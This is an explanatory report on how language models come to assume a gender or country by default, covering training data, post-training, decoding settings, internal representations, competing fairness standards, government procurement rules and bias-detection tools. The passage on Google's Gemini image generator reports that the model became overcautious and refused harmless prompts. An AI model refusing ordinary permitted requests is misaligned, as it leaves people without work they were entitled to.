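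Countries are also poor stand-ins for cultures. Daryani and colleagues point out that values change at different speeds and sometimes reverse, and that treating them as fixed encourages people to see national traits as permanent. A national average also hides disagreement within a country. Wedgwood and colleagues reduced this problem slightly by matching language as well as country, comparing answers in French for Canada with those of Canadians interviewed in French.

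Even a model that matched a national average perfectly could fail a writer who has particular people in mind. One playwright who used Fabula wanted a "sassy" character like the older Central Asian women the playwright knew, but the app kept making the character bland.

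## How training and generation produce defaults

The first OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, learned from text in which women outnumber men in only 28 of 220 jobs. The base model wrote about men even more often than they appear in that text. After post-training, the model wrote about women more often than men in most jobs. The institute publishes the training text and a copy of the model from each stage, so outsiders can see at which stage a default assumption appears or reverses.

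### Men as the unstated case in web text

A base model learns which words tend to appear together, so its defaults depend partly on how writers use words for people. Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022), in *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, studied this in a copy of the web from May 2017 that contains over 630 billion words from 2.96 billion pages, mostly in English. They scored the similarity of two words by the angle between their word embeddings. Words that always appear in the same contexts score close to 1, and words that never do score close to 0. For example, "scientist" scores 0.77 with "researcher" but 0.20 with "smart".

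The team compared 30 words for people in general, such as "person" and "humanity", with 38 words for women and 36 for men. The general words were closer to the words for men than to those for women by 0.465 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. An earlier study of embeddings found a much larger effect, 1.24, for the association of men with science and women with the arts.

Counting "he" and "she" would not have shown this, because "he" could be more common just because writers also use it for people of any gender. Bailey and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without "he" and "man" and got a similar result.

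The study also compared 538 words for personal traits with words for men and women. Words for men were about equally close to stereotypically male traits, such as "brave", and stereotypically female ones, such as "compassionate". Words for women were closer to the stereotypically female traits. Together, the findings show that people writing on the web describe men as people in general and women more narrowly.

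Defaults probably arise in part because writers leave out what they expect readers to assume. Someone who writes "a female surgeon" about a woman may write just "a surgeon" about a man. A model that learns from many such sentences will tend to follow "a surgeon" with "he". Bailey and colleagues measured embeddings, not chatbot output, so this claim about what models write is an inference.

Countries can go unstated in the same way. An American news site can mention "the Supreme Court" without adding "of the United States", because its readers know which court it means. A model trained on many such pages could learn that an unnamed country is usually the United States. This would fit the American answers to questions about emergency numbers and taxes, but it is a hypothesis. The dominance of English makes it more plausible, since less than 2% of Dolma, the first OLMo's training data, is in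 other languages.

### From the training text to the model

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024; final version 2026), in *How far can bias go?*, traced the link between gender and jobs from the training dataset Dolma into the model OLMo. Dolma contains about three trillion tokens, so they sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 jobs. They searched these for sentences that contained both the job and a gendered word, such as "she" or "him". They counted a text as being about a woman or a man only if all its gendered words matched that gender.

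They then gave the model 23 kinds of prompt about each job, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", and collected 50 replies to each under four generation settings. They repeated this with two later versions of the model. The developers had trained one on example answers, and the other on example answers and then on preferences between answers.

To compare the text with the models, the team measured how far each job was from an equal split:

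distance = |share of women − 50%|

Homemaker, the most female job in Dolma at 84.8%, has a distance of 34.8 points. The table shows the average distance in percentage points.

| Jobs | Dolma text | Base model | Trained on example answers | Trained on preferences as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 220 | 25 | 35 | 21 | 25 |
| Construction and extraction | 37 | 43 | 28 | 23 |
| Computing and mathematics | 32 | 37 | 1 | 18 |
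| Healthcare support | 1 | 2 | 25 | 37 |

The base model exaggerated the gender imbalance in its training text, Dolma, by about ten points on average. A job with a 75–25 split in Dolma typically had an 85–15 split in the model's output, usually in favour of men.

The final model and Dolma have the same average distance, 25 points, but Dolma mostly favours men and the final model mostly favours women. Anyone who looked only at the average distance would conclude that post-training had changed nothing.

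Post-training increased the share of women in most jobs, with the smallest increase in manual work. It changed the overall share of women more than it changed the ranking of jobs by that share. The base model's share of women in each job closely tracked the share in Dolma, and the later models' shares still tracked it moderately.

The exact figures may be inaccurate for two reasons. The word counts include gendered words regardless of whom they refer to, so "The surgeon told her the results" would count as a sentence about a female surgeon. The prompts also differed slightly between stages, because a base model needs an unfinished sentence and an assistant needs a question. Neither problem is likely to explain a reversal from mostly men to mostly women.

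### How a preference becomes a pronoun

The temperature setting changes a model's probabilities before the system picks a word. If a word has probability p and the temperature is T, its new probability is:

new probability = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all possible words)

Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 60% and "she" 40%, and no other word is possible. A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities, because the exponent 1/T is 2. This gives 0.36 for "he" and 0.16 for "she". Dividing each by their sum, 0.52, makes them add up to 1 again and gives "he" a new probability of about 69%.

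| Temperature | "He" | "She" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 45% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 12% |
| Always take the likeliest word | 100% | 0% |

Temperature never changes which word is likelier, but many systems also discard unlikely words. For example, when a setting called top-p is 0.9, the system keeps only the smallest group of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. If "he" has a probability of 92%, the system keeps only "he" and will never write "she" at that point.

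Later pronouns usually match the first, so a single random choice of pronoun at 60–40 odds sets the character's gender for the whole story. A name can set it even earlier, since a surgeon called Elena will almost certainly be "she".

Temperature can change how much a model's stories vary for the same prompt without much changing the overall share of women in them. In *Who Gets Unmasked?*, Che, Haque and colleagues (2026) had Alibaba's Qwen2.5 write stories about people in 60 jobs. Women were 78.6% of the protagonists at a temperature of 1 and 81.7% when the model always took the most likely word. A model that always takes the most likely word writes the same story every time it receives the same prompt, so the second figure means that about four in five prompts always produced a woman and most of the others always produced a man.

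This helps explain why studies disagree about how much the settings matter. Thaler and colleagues found that the type of prompt and the generation setting together explained less than 3% of the variation in the share of women. But their lowest temperature was 0.7, which raises a 60% chance of "he" to only 64%. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (2022) included the extreme case, in which the system always takes the likeliest word. It reports disproportionately high bias scores for GPT-2 at that setting, and warns that an arbitrary choice of settings can change a study's conclusions.

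### When the software reverses the model's preference

Che and colleagues focused mainly on diffusion language models, a newer type that starts with a row of blanks and fills in a few at a time, in almost any order rather than from left to right. At each step, the model predicts a word for every blank, keeps some of the predictions and tries the rest again.

LLaDA, an open diffusion model, by default keeps the proposals with the highest probabilities. The model already proposes the less likely pronoun less often, and this rule also makes it less likely to keep that pronoun. Che and colleagues estimate that this rule multiplies the odds of the more likely pronoun by about 2.3, which lowers a 40% chance of "she" to 22%.

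The order in which the system fills the blanks separately affects the protagonist's gender. By default, LLaDA first fills the blanks it is most confident about, and in these stories the early words tended to make a man more likely by the time the system reached the pronoun. To check this, the researchers took half-finished stories about jobs for which the model had no strong gender preference. Some had been begun in order of confidence and others in random order, and the researchers completed them all in random order. The protagonist was a man in 69% of the stories begun in order of confidence and 49% of those begun in random order.

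The generated text can be the opposite of what the model's probabilities imply. For one prompt about a manager, LLaDA assigned a 66% probability to the manager being a woman, but its default software wrote a woman in 21% of the stories. Speeding up generation by filling four blanks per step instead of one raised the share of male protagonists from 55% to 80% in jobs where the model had no strong preference.

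Che and colleagues largely removed the effect by having the software choose the pronoun before any other word. Most chatbots write from left to right and don't have this problem, but the experiment shows that generation software can produce a default that the model's probabilities don't support.

### What each stage of post-training changed in OLMo 3

Temperature only strengthens or weakens an existing preference, so it can't explain why assistants write more women than base models do. To investigate this difference, Gadhia and colleagues compared four stages of OLMo 3, the newer model in the same family. The first was the base model, which the developers then trained on about 2.1 million example exchanges, next on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check.

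The researchers asked each version for a story of up to 300 words about someone in one of 15 jobs, who either had or had not been to university. They told the model to fill in missing details such as name, gender and ethnicity. They generated 20 stories for each combination of version, job and education at each of four temperatures, producing 9,600 stories in total.

They report the results as odds, the chance that a character is a woman divided by the chance that the character is a man. The odds are 1 if half the characters are women and 3 if three-quarters are. The table shows how many times higher the odds were than in the base model. The last two columns convert this into percentages for two invented jobs, one where the base model wrote 50% women and one where it wrote 10%.

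| Stage | Odds of a woman compared with the base model | 95% confidence interval | A job that began at 50% | A job that began at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 2.31 times | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% | 20% |
| Preferences | 2.77 times | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% | 24% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.14 times | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% | 26% |

Most of the increase came during training on example answers. Gadhia and colleagues describe a steady rise from stage to stage, but the confidence intervals for the three stages overlap heavily. There is strong evidence that each stage is above the base model, but weaker evidence that the second and third stages each added to the increase.

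Differences between jobs were far larger than those between training stages. Compared with an artist, a secretary had 8.2 times the odds of being a woman, a nurse 7.4 times, an engineer 0.23 times and a carpenter 0.006 times. Carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women after post-training. A university education doubled the odds of being a woman, whatever the job.

The odds of a woman at a temperature of 1 were about 0.4 times those at 0.2. The formula predicts a drop for a model that leans towards women, because a higher temperature raises the probability of the less likely gender.

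Post-training changed the descriptions as well as the choice of gender. In a second set of stories, where the prompt stated the gender, stories about men were more varied in content after each stage than the base model's, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For stories about women, the increase was 0.27 after training on example answers and no longer statistically significant after the later stages. This gap between women and men largely disappeared when the prompt left the gender open.

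Post-training may not be the only source of the lean towards women. In a preliminary check of 84 jobs, the base version of OLMo 3 already wrote a higher share of women than US labour statistics show for nearly every job. The base version of the first OLMo leaned towards men, as did GPT-2 XL, which made 82% of its protagonists male.

The different prompts may explain some of this, since asking a model for a person's name and gender differs from asking it to finish a sentence. It may also matter that modern base models have often already seen assistant-style text. OLMo 3, for example, goes through an extra stage called mid-training, with 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning, before post-training begins.

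### The search for a cause in the training examples

In the example answers, Gadhia and colleagues counted 2,412,130 female words, such as "she" and "mother", and 2,239,724 male ones, a surplus of 7.7%. We might expect a much larger surplus if these answers caused most of the increase. A model that simply copied this balance would have female-to-male odds of about 1.08, far from a 2.31-fold increase. Despite the surplus of female words, most of the 284 jobs mentioned were associated mainly with men.

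The counts make it unlikely that the model just copied the overall frequency of "she", but they are weaker evidence about whether it copied the gender associated with each job. The researchers measured that association by labelling users' messages, whereas a model in this kind of training mainly learns to write the assistant's replies. If users mention male engineers and the example replies contain stories about female ones, the audit would not count the female engineers. Counting the characters in the assistant's stories by job and gender would be a better test.

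Researchers can trace some defaults to a source. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced the stories about lighthouses and a man called Elias to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. A name or a plot is easier to trace than a gender, because "Elias" is much rarer in ordinary text than "she".

Removing the training examples that display a habit may not remove the habit. Rosser and Lee tested this with a scaled-down version of OLMo 3's training, using about 25,000 examples. They chose seven habits, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they used several methods to rank the examples by how much they seemed to contribute to it. They then removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model and compared the result with that of removing the same number at random.

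For most habits, targeted removal worked no better than random removal. The main exception was refusing harmful requests, which became less common. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet after the team removed the most suspicious 10% of examples, the model told users that their feelings were valid just as often. Deleting every bold marker from the examples didn't reduce the share of answers with bold text either.

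The ranking methods had some use in a separate test. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which are known to make a model behave badly in other ways, with 6,000 harmless ones. A language model acting as judge found 97% of the risky examples, and removing the examples it selected eliminated the bad behaviour.

The explanation they favor is that the model had already learned how an assistant behaves in mid-training, and that almost any further training on chat brings out the assistant's whole character. When they trained it only on coding problems, its answers still became more politically liberal and more likely to present both sides.

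The surplus of women could also be part of such a character, which would explain why the word counts don't account for it, but nobody has tested that. Rosser and Lee didn't study gender, and their version of the training was much smaller than the real one. Filtering also worked somewhat better when they started from a model that had not been through mid-training.

### Why assistants repeat themselves

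Post-training also makes a model's choices less varied. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models asked to choose at random among equally likely options gave the same one more than 94% of the time. For some prompts, the favourite was over a million times as likely as an alternative. Raising the temperature to 2 would reduce that ratio to its square root, which is still more than a thousand.

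Researchers disagree about which stages of training reduce the variety of a model's outputs. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites evidence that variety falls at every stage of post-training. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a study in which training on example answers preserved variety but training on preferences reduced it.

A leading explanation is that people who compare answers tend to prefer text that sounds familiar, so preference training rewards the most typical answer. This could explain why some models make nearly everyone in a job the same gender. It doesn't explain why the favoured gender would change from male to female, because a preference for typical answers should strengthen whichever gender was already more common.

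Longer answers can change a default as well, as with the extra American answers that models give after instruction tuning.

### Gender inside the network

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every word. Researchers can read gender from these numbers. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (An, Baumler and colleagues, 2025) uses nine pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", to find the main direction in which the numbers for paired words differ. It then measures how far 470 first names lie along that direction in four open models.

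The positions of the names matched how often Americans give them to girls or boys. They also shifted with the job in the sentence, moving towards the female end near "nurse" and towards the male end near "comedian". But a name's position only partly predicted whether the model would make a biased guess about the person's job.

Other researchers have looked for the individual numbers, called neurons, that represent gender. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) reports that words such as "nurse" and "guard" activate neurons in the early layers, and that these neurons change the probabilities of "woman" and "man". *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) also reports that most gender neurons are in the early layers, though their distribution differs between Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

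Veloso and Schütze (2026) found in *GKnow* that switching these neurons off to remove a default assumption does damage elsewhere. They compared sentences in which the gender follows from a word's meaning, as with "sister" and "she", with sentences in which it follows from a stereotype, as with "nurse" and "she". For each kind, they looked for the smallest set of connections that could reproduce at least 80% of the model's behaviour.

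The parts of the models used to guess gender from a stereotype overlapped heavily with the parts used when a pronoun gave the gender. In one comparison, the connections that Llama 3.1 used for stereotyped guesses were enough to fully reproduce its performance on the pronoun cases. When the researchers switched off the neurons most involved in the stereotypes, the models became much worse at matching "she" to words such as "woman". Some standard bias tests would miss this damage because they don't check whether the model still gets such cases right.

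A network can also contain information that doesn't affect its output, so researchers who find gender information inside a model still have to show that it affects the replies. *It's How You Ask* (2026) examined requests signed with a woman's or a man's name. A simple classifier could recover the gender of the name from the model's internal numbers up to 72% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing, but the name had no effect on the replies.

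### A female signal that fades

Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, took that further step with models that answer questions about pictures. For each of 15 jobs, they generated 60 images of a worker whose face was hidden or missing, and a person checked that none revealed the worker's gender. They then showed the images to four open models: two versions of Qwen, plus LLaVA and InternVL.

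When the researchers asked what the person was doing, three of the models almost always used neutral wording such as "the person". LLaVA sometimes gave the person a gender, usually male. The researchers then asked the models to guess "male" or "female" in one word.

| Job | Women in the US workforce | "Male" guesses, lowest to highest of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 4.7% | 100% |
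| Pilot | 7.0% | 58–88% |
| Florist | 66.0% | 82–88% |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 33–58% |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 88–97% |
| Babysitter | 93.2% | 72–97% |
| Makeup artist | 98.0% | 12–40% |

To see what happened before the answer, the team developed a score for each small patch of an image at each layer. They converted the patch's numbers into a form that they could compare with words, then found the 20 closest words in a list of female and male terms:

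score = (female words among the 20 − male words among the 20) / 20

If 14 of the 20 words are female, the score is 0.4. An image's score is the average over the 5% of patches with the strongest association in either direction.

The scores for firefighters and construction workers were male from the first layers to the last. Those for nurses and makeup artists stayed female but weakened near the end. The scores for florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers became female in the middle layers and then fell sharply, in some cases becoming male. The team found no job with the reverse pattern, in which a male score faded and the model answered "female".

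The middle layers affect the answer. Removing the gender direction from one middle layer of a Qwen model cut its "female" guesses for nurses from 65% to 30%, and for preschool teachers from 60% to 40%. Its "female" guesses for firefighters stayed at 0%. Adding a female direction could change a "male" answer to "female", while adding a random one did not. These tests used only 20 or 30 images per job, and they don't show what weakens the female signal in the later layers.

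Clothing also affected the scores. A pink hat roughly halved the male score of construction workers, and nurses in pink scrubs had more than twice the female score of nurses in blue scrubs.

The study doesn't explain how a chatbot chooses a surgeon's gender in a story. When the researchers gave the same Qwen model only the name of a job, the female signal for nurses, florists and librarians grew stronger towards the output, so the fading is specific to images. This is consistent with the contrast between stories, in which most workers are women, and pictures, in which models still tend to see or draw men. However, image generators are a different kind of system, and the team did not test them.

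### Did developers intend it?

Developers may have noticed the old male default and overcorrected. They use post-training to reduce bias, as Gadhia and colleagues point out, and the increase in women begins at the stage where developers choose the example answers. The size of the increase also fits an overcorrection, since OLMo 3 already wrote more women than the labour statistics show and then moved further from them.

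These results don't show what the developers intended. A deliberate effort to counter stereotypes would presumably have targeted carpenters and mechanics first, but these remained almost entirely male. The audit of OLMo 3's examples only counted words, so it can't confirm or rule out such an effort. Thaler and colleagues attribute the change in the first OLMo to the data added in post-training, but they didn't analyze that data in depth.

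In the picture study, post-training seems to have strengthened a fading of the female signal that was already there. Marin-Llobet and colleagues found the same pattern, in a milder form, in the base version of one Qwen model, which had not been through post-training. This makes it less likely that developers taught the model to hide a bias, as the paper's statement that it "has learned not to express" its bias could suggest.

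Training can also work against its stated aim. Ovalle, Pavasovic and colleagues (2025), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, studied 16 versions of Llama and Pythia models, some trained on preferences meant to make them helpful and harmless. The researchers gave the models openings such as "Alex is genderfluid and" and measured how much more often the continuations were negative about transgender and non-binary people than about other women and men.

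In the largest Llama model, the gap was 3.9 percentage points before post-training and 13.1 after training on example answers and preferences. Preference training on its own reduced the gap in three of the four base models, so its effect depended on the stage before it. The test measured treatment rather than default assumptions, but the results are a reason not to infer a developer's intentions from a model's behaviour.

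For GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, outside researchers can't make even these comparisons, because the companies publish neither the base models nor the training data.

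## Competing standards for a good default

To judge from a count of the women in a model's stories whether the model is wrong, we also need a standard. There are at least five: a model could match the real population, show groups equally, stay neutral, fit the user's context, or ask the user. The table applies each standard to the request "Write a story about a nurse". It uses the US workforce figures given in Marin-Llobet and colleagues' study of pictures, which put women at 87.3% of nurses.

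| Standard | 100 stories from the same prompt | What a single user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Match the population | About 87 women and 13 men | Usually a woman |
| Show groups equally | 50 women and 50 men, if those are the only groups | A woman or a man, with equal chances |
| Stay neutral | 100 nurses with no stated gender | "The nurse", "I" or "they" |
| Fit the context | Depends on the setting and the purpose | A man, if the story is for a campaign to recruit men |
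| Ask | No stories until the user replies | A question about the nurse |

### Matching the real population

A model whose defaults match the population gives readers an accurate picture, and anyone can check those defaults against published figures. This standard also spares developers from deciding how the world ought to look. But labour statistics partly reflect past discrimination and social pressure, and a model that copies them presents the results as normal. A defender of this standard could reply that the statistics are still true, and that hiding the shortage of male nurses would not bring more men into nursing.

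Matching the population is different from guessing well. Suppose we score a model on how often its nurse has the same gender as a nurse drawn at random from the US workforce. A model that always writes a woman succeeds 87.3% of the time. A model that writes women and men in the right proportions succeeds less often:

0.873² + 0.127² ≈ 0.78

Training that rewards the likeliest answer to each request can therefore pull a model away from the population as a whole.

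Someone also has to choose whose statistics to use. Mickel and colleagues list their reliance on US figures as a limitation. US and global shares were close on average in Contreras's audit, but the figures for a single job in a single country could differ much more. The right figures also depend on the period, so a story set in 1960 would need figures from 1960.

### Showing groups equally

An equal split doesn't require statistics or a choice of country. It suits fiction, where characters don't have to be typical, and it gives female and male readers the same chance of reading about a nurse of their own gender. However, it requires deciding which groups to count. Mickel and colleagues cite a figure of 1.6% for the non-binary share of the US population, so including non-binary people as a third equal group would make them about 20 times as common as they are in that population. A looser version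 avoids this by requiring only that every group appears regularly and that no job is given only to one gender.

A more serious objection, from Mickel and colleagues, is that a model that writes more women may also spread more stereotyped descriptions of them. That is a good reason to check the descriptions, but writing fewer women would not improve them.

Mickel and colleagues also suspect that developers tried to increase the number of women rather than balance the genders, which would require many more male nurses.

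### Staying neutral

Of the five standards, only neutral wording removes the default assumption from the text altogether, because it adds nothing the user didn't request. A sentence such as "Nurses must wash their hands" loses little by being neutral.

Readers may still assign a gender to a neutral character, as many people did with the surgeon in the riddle, and many probably picture a woman when they read about a nurse. Neutral characters can also replace female ones, as they seem to in stories about talking animals. A defender of neutrality could answer that a reader who pictures a woman is free to picture someone else, whereas "she" specifies a woman. That reply is weaker in Spanish, where the writer usually has to choose a gender for the nurse.

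Neutrality can also remove information that matters. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (Dhingra, 2026) cites evidence that leaving out a patient's age or race can avoid stereotypes but make a diagnosis less accurate.

### Fitting the context

A model that considers a story's setting, readers and purpose, as a good human writer would, is more useful than one that applies fixed demographic proportions everywhere. For example, a nurse in a convent infirmary is probably a nun, regardless of labour statistics.

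The model could start using the user's own characteristics as context. Dhingra cites research in which personalised answers reinforced stereotypes. For instance, a model might write about a nurse for a user called Emily and a surgeon for one called James. Developers could reduce this risk by having the model use what users say about the story and ignore what it could guess about them.

In February 2024, Google apologised for images that ignored the context, three weeks after it added an image generator to its Gemini app. Mickel and colleagues report that when users requested a portrait of one of America's Founding Fathers, some images showed people who appeared to be Black, Asian or Indigenous. Google stopped the app from generating pictures of people while it worked on a fix. According to Michigan Public (2024), its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the offensive and biased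 responses were "completely unacceptable".

Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for a picture of football players, for example, probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts.

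Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, also said the company wanted Gemini to show a range of people when the prompt doesn't describe them, and to follow the prompt when it specifies a type of person or a historical or cultural setting. A request for "a nurse" should therefore produce a range, but the policy doesn't specify whether that range should match the workforce or be split equally.

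Critics of diversity policies treat the images as proof that ideology had overridden accuracy. Mickel and colleagues conclude more narrowly that Google may have changed who appeared without considering the context. Google's account partly supports both views, since the company sought variety deliberately but did not intend the historical errors. The case is strong evidence against applying variety to every prompt, but it gives little reason to avoid variety when a prompt really does leave open who should appear.

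### Asking

When a user requests a story about a nurse without giving the nurse's gender, the model can ask instead of guessing, since only the user knows what they want. But the request also leaves out the nurse's name, age, hospital and country, and someone who wants a 100-word story may prefer any nurse to answering five questions. Asking also fails when nobody is there to answer, as when a program requests thousands of profiles.

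A model could ask the user for missing details only when a wrong guess would cause serious problems, such as when the user's country determines which tax rules apply. For a story about a nurse, it could write first and then mention the gender it chose, so that the user can change it with one more message.

### Fiction, facts and advice

Dhingra argues that the value of variety in a model's output depends on the task. When a question has one right answer, such as "What is the capital of France?", variety means some answers are wrong. In creative writing and brainstorming, people want variety. When a model represents groups of people, too little variety leaves some of them out. For safety, consistency matters most, because a model that refuses a dangerous request only some of the time is not safe.

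One request can involve several of these aims. If a user asks how to manage severe chronic pain, the medical facts and dosage warnings should always be the same, but the answer should offer a range of treatments. Dhingra acknowledges that the framework identifies such conflicts without resolving them.

For nurses, the argument supports different standards for different tasks. A factual text about who works in nursing should match the actual workforce. Advice about a nurse's licence should fit the user's country, and the model should ask if the country is unclear. In fiction, a model could defensibly match the workforce's gender split or write equal numbers of men and women, but making every nurse a woman is hard to defend.

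When each story has only one nurse, variety has to come from differences between stories, which no individual user sees. Dhingra cites evidence that current models tend to combine several views within one answer, which reduces variety between answers.

How readers will use a text is a better guide to the right standard than whether its characters are real. Medical students, for example, may learn who gets a disease from training cases about invented patients. GPT-4's invented heart-failure patients were mostly men, which gave a false picture of the illness even though no single patient was an error.

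### What governments require

The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, sets out two principles for the language models that US federal agencies buy (Federal Register, 2025). "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan and not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily find out about them.

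According to the order, Americans will rely on AI to learn and get information, so a social agenda inside a model can distort what they are told. The order counts "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as part of DEI, and cites a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. Its supporters can fairly point out that it doesn't restrict what companies sell to the public, and that it lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the system prompt.

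The order doesn't settle whether a fictional nurse should be a man or a woman. The truth-seeking principle covers requests for facts, so it doesn't require fictional nurses to match labour statistics. The neutrality principle might rule out deliberately training a model to make half its nurses men, if an agency regarded that as an ideological judgment. It probably wouldn't rule out an unintended surplus of women, and it might allow a deliberate policy that users could easily read about.

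*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), guidance from the head of the White House budget office, tells agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must ask vendors for several documents, including a summary of the model, and for a way for users to report violations. They may also request the results of bias tests. The guidance repeats the neutrality principle but omits the words "such as DEI". It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise. Agencies have to follow it for image generators only "where practicable".

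The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) tells contracting officers to require bias testing as well as neutrality, so the rules don't treat all work on bias as ideological. It defines bias as "systematic prejudice or unfairness in AI outcomes" but doesn't specify a reference distribution.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, has since softened its wording. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the GSA's new contract clause drops the ban on building in ideological judgments and most mentions of "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately. The government keeps the right to test models for bias and "unsolicited ideological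 content", and to suspend their use at any time. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, gives 19 October 2026 as the effective date and expects formal rulemaking to follow.

The order remains in force. In *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, Harper (2026) describes a 20 October memo in which the Pentagon tells military buyers that compliance is mandatory and gives them contract language they can adapt.

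Some critics consider the rules too weak. Hickok (2026) objects that the budget office's guidance lets vendors evaluate themselves, with little examination of existing contracts. Others worry that the rules give officials too much power. Will (2026) collected reactions to the GSA clause in *‘Hallelujah’*. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the shorter clause a better balance, but thought an official could still use it to pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supported testing for bias but said that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Ordinary users also disagree about what counts as bias.

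Canada's government encourages its staff to use inclusive language. Wray (2024), in *Writing Inclusive Prompts*, an article from the federal government's training school, advises civil servants to ask for it in their prompts, arguing that it shows respect and avoids assuming anyone's gender. The results can seem excessive. In one example, ChatGPT reviewed an invitation to a staff picnic and suggested replacing "family members" with "loved ones".

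This advice conflicts only partly with the US order, because the advice leaves the choice to the user. The order allows judgments that the user's prompt calls for, so a model that follows the order could still write about a nurse without stating a gender if a user asked it to.

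## How tools detect unsupported assumptions

A tool that checks a single text can flag an unsupported assumption, meaning a gendered or culture-specific detail that nothing in the source or the request justifies. It can't show that the model is biased, because a model with no gender bias would still write a male engineer about half the time. Showing bias requires sending the same prompt many times and counting the results.

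Suppose a user requests "a short paragraph about an engineer who installs a water pump" and a model writes this reply, invented here for illustration:

> The engineer checked his notes and tightened the last bolt. The new pump had cost $4,000, and he wanted it running before Thanksgiving.

The request doesn't mention a man or a country. The price and the holiday both come from one assumption about the setting, as in the story about the surgeon in Boston. A good checker would therefore raise two points: the engineer's gender and the country, which is probably the United States but could be Canada.

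Word lists and trained classifiers need only the text. A language model with a rubric can also compare the text with the request. Repeated sampling and some swap tests need access to the model that wrote the text.

### Word lists

The simplest checkers search a text for words on a list, mark each match and usually suggest a replacement. One open-source example for English is *retext-equality*, which the unified collective of developers maintains. For each match, it reports the position, the phrase, the suggested alternatives and sometimes a note. In a sentence about web design containing "obviously the parent element will collapse", it flags "obviously" as potentially insensitive, presumably because the point may not be obvious to every reader.

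The documentation for alex, a checker built on retext-equality, includes an example of a false alarm. In "A message for this sentence will pop up", alex flags "pop" and suggests "parent", as if the word meant "dad". Writers can turn off a rule for a passage by adding a comment to the file.

An older version of alex flagged "his" in "We've confirmed his identity", so it would also flag "his" in the paragraph about the engineer. That flag would be right, but the tool would produce the same flag if the user had asked for a male engineer. The tool would miss the price and the holiday unless someone had added the dollar sign and "Thanksgiving" to its word list. It would then flag every dollar price, even in a story that the user had set in Chicago.

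Microsoft Word's optional checks for inclusive language have also ignored context. A writer tested them on passages from their own history of pronouns and described the results on a University of Illinois blog. Word suggested a neutral replacement for "men and women" in a passage about how early pronouns covered only men and women. It also suggested a gender-neutral pronoun for "he/she" in a draft of Virginia Woolf's *Orlando*, where the hero becomes a woman. Word suggested no change to "himself" in the same sentence, so following its advice would have produced "Then they dressed himself."

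German needs more than a list, because nouns change form and a masculine noun can be generic. Pomerenke (2022), in *INCLUSIFY*, describes a tool that combines a database of masculine terms and their alternatives with software that analyses the grammar. Two measures describe how well such a tool finds what it is looking for:

precision = correct flags / all flags

recall = correct flags / all real cases

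Inclusify had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.89. For every 100 real cases, it would therefore find 89 and raise about 20 false alarms.

Even a tool that detected the generic masculine perfectly would not flag the engineer. In a German version of the paragraph, *der Ingenieur* would refer to one particular man, so the masculine noun would be correct. The model's unsupported assumption is that the engineer is a man. According to Pomerenke, a German project called Genderly could often distinguish generic masculine nouns from those that refer to particular men, but a tool that did this well would be even less likely to flag the engineer.

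### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from sentences that people have labelled, for example as biased or neutral. It then estimates the probability that a new sentence is biased, and the tool flags the sentence if that probability passes a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed cases.

*Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (Ghai, 2023) describes FairText, a prototype that combines three techniques. A word list catches terms such as "mankind", and a classifier looks for gender-biased expressions. Coreference resolution software, which identifies who a pronoun refers to, flags "he" or "she" when it refers to a common noun such as "professor".

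In the sample paragraph, the coreference step should connect "his" and "he" to "the engineer" and flag both pronouns. The classifier would probably find nothing, since "The engineer checked his notes" isn't a sexist expression. FairText covers only gender, so it would also miss the price and the holiday. Because it doesn't consider the user's request, it would flag the pronouns even if the user had asked for a male engineer.

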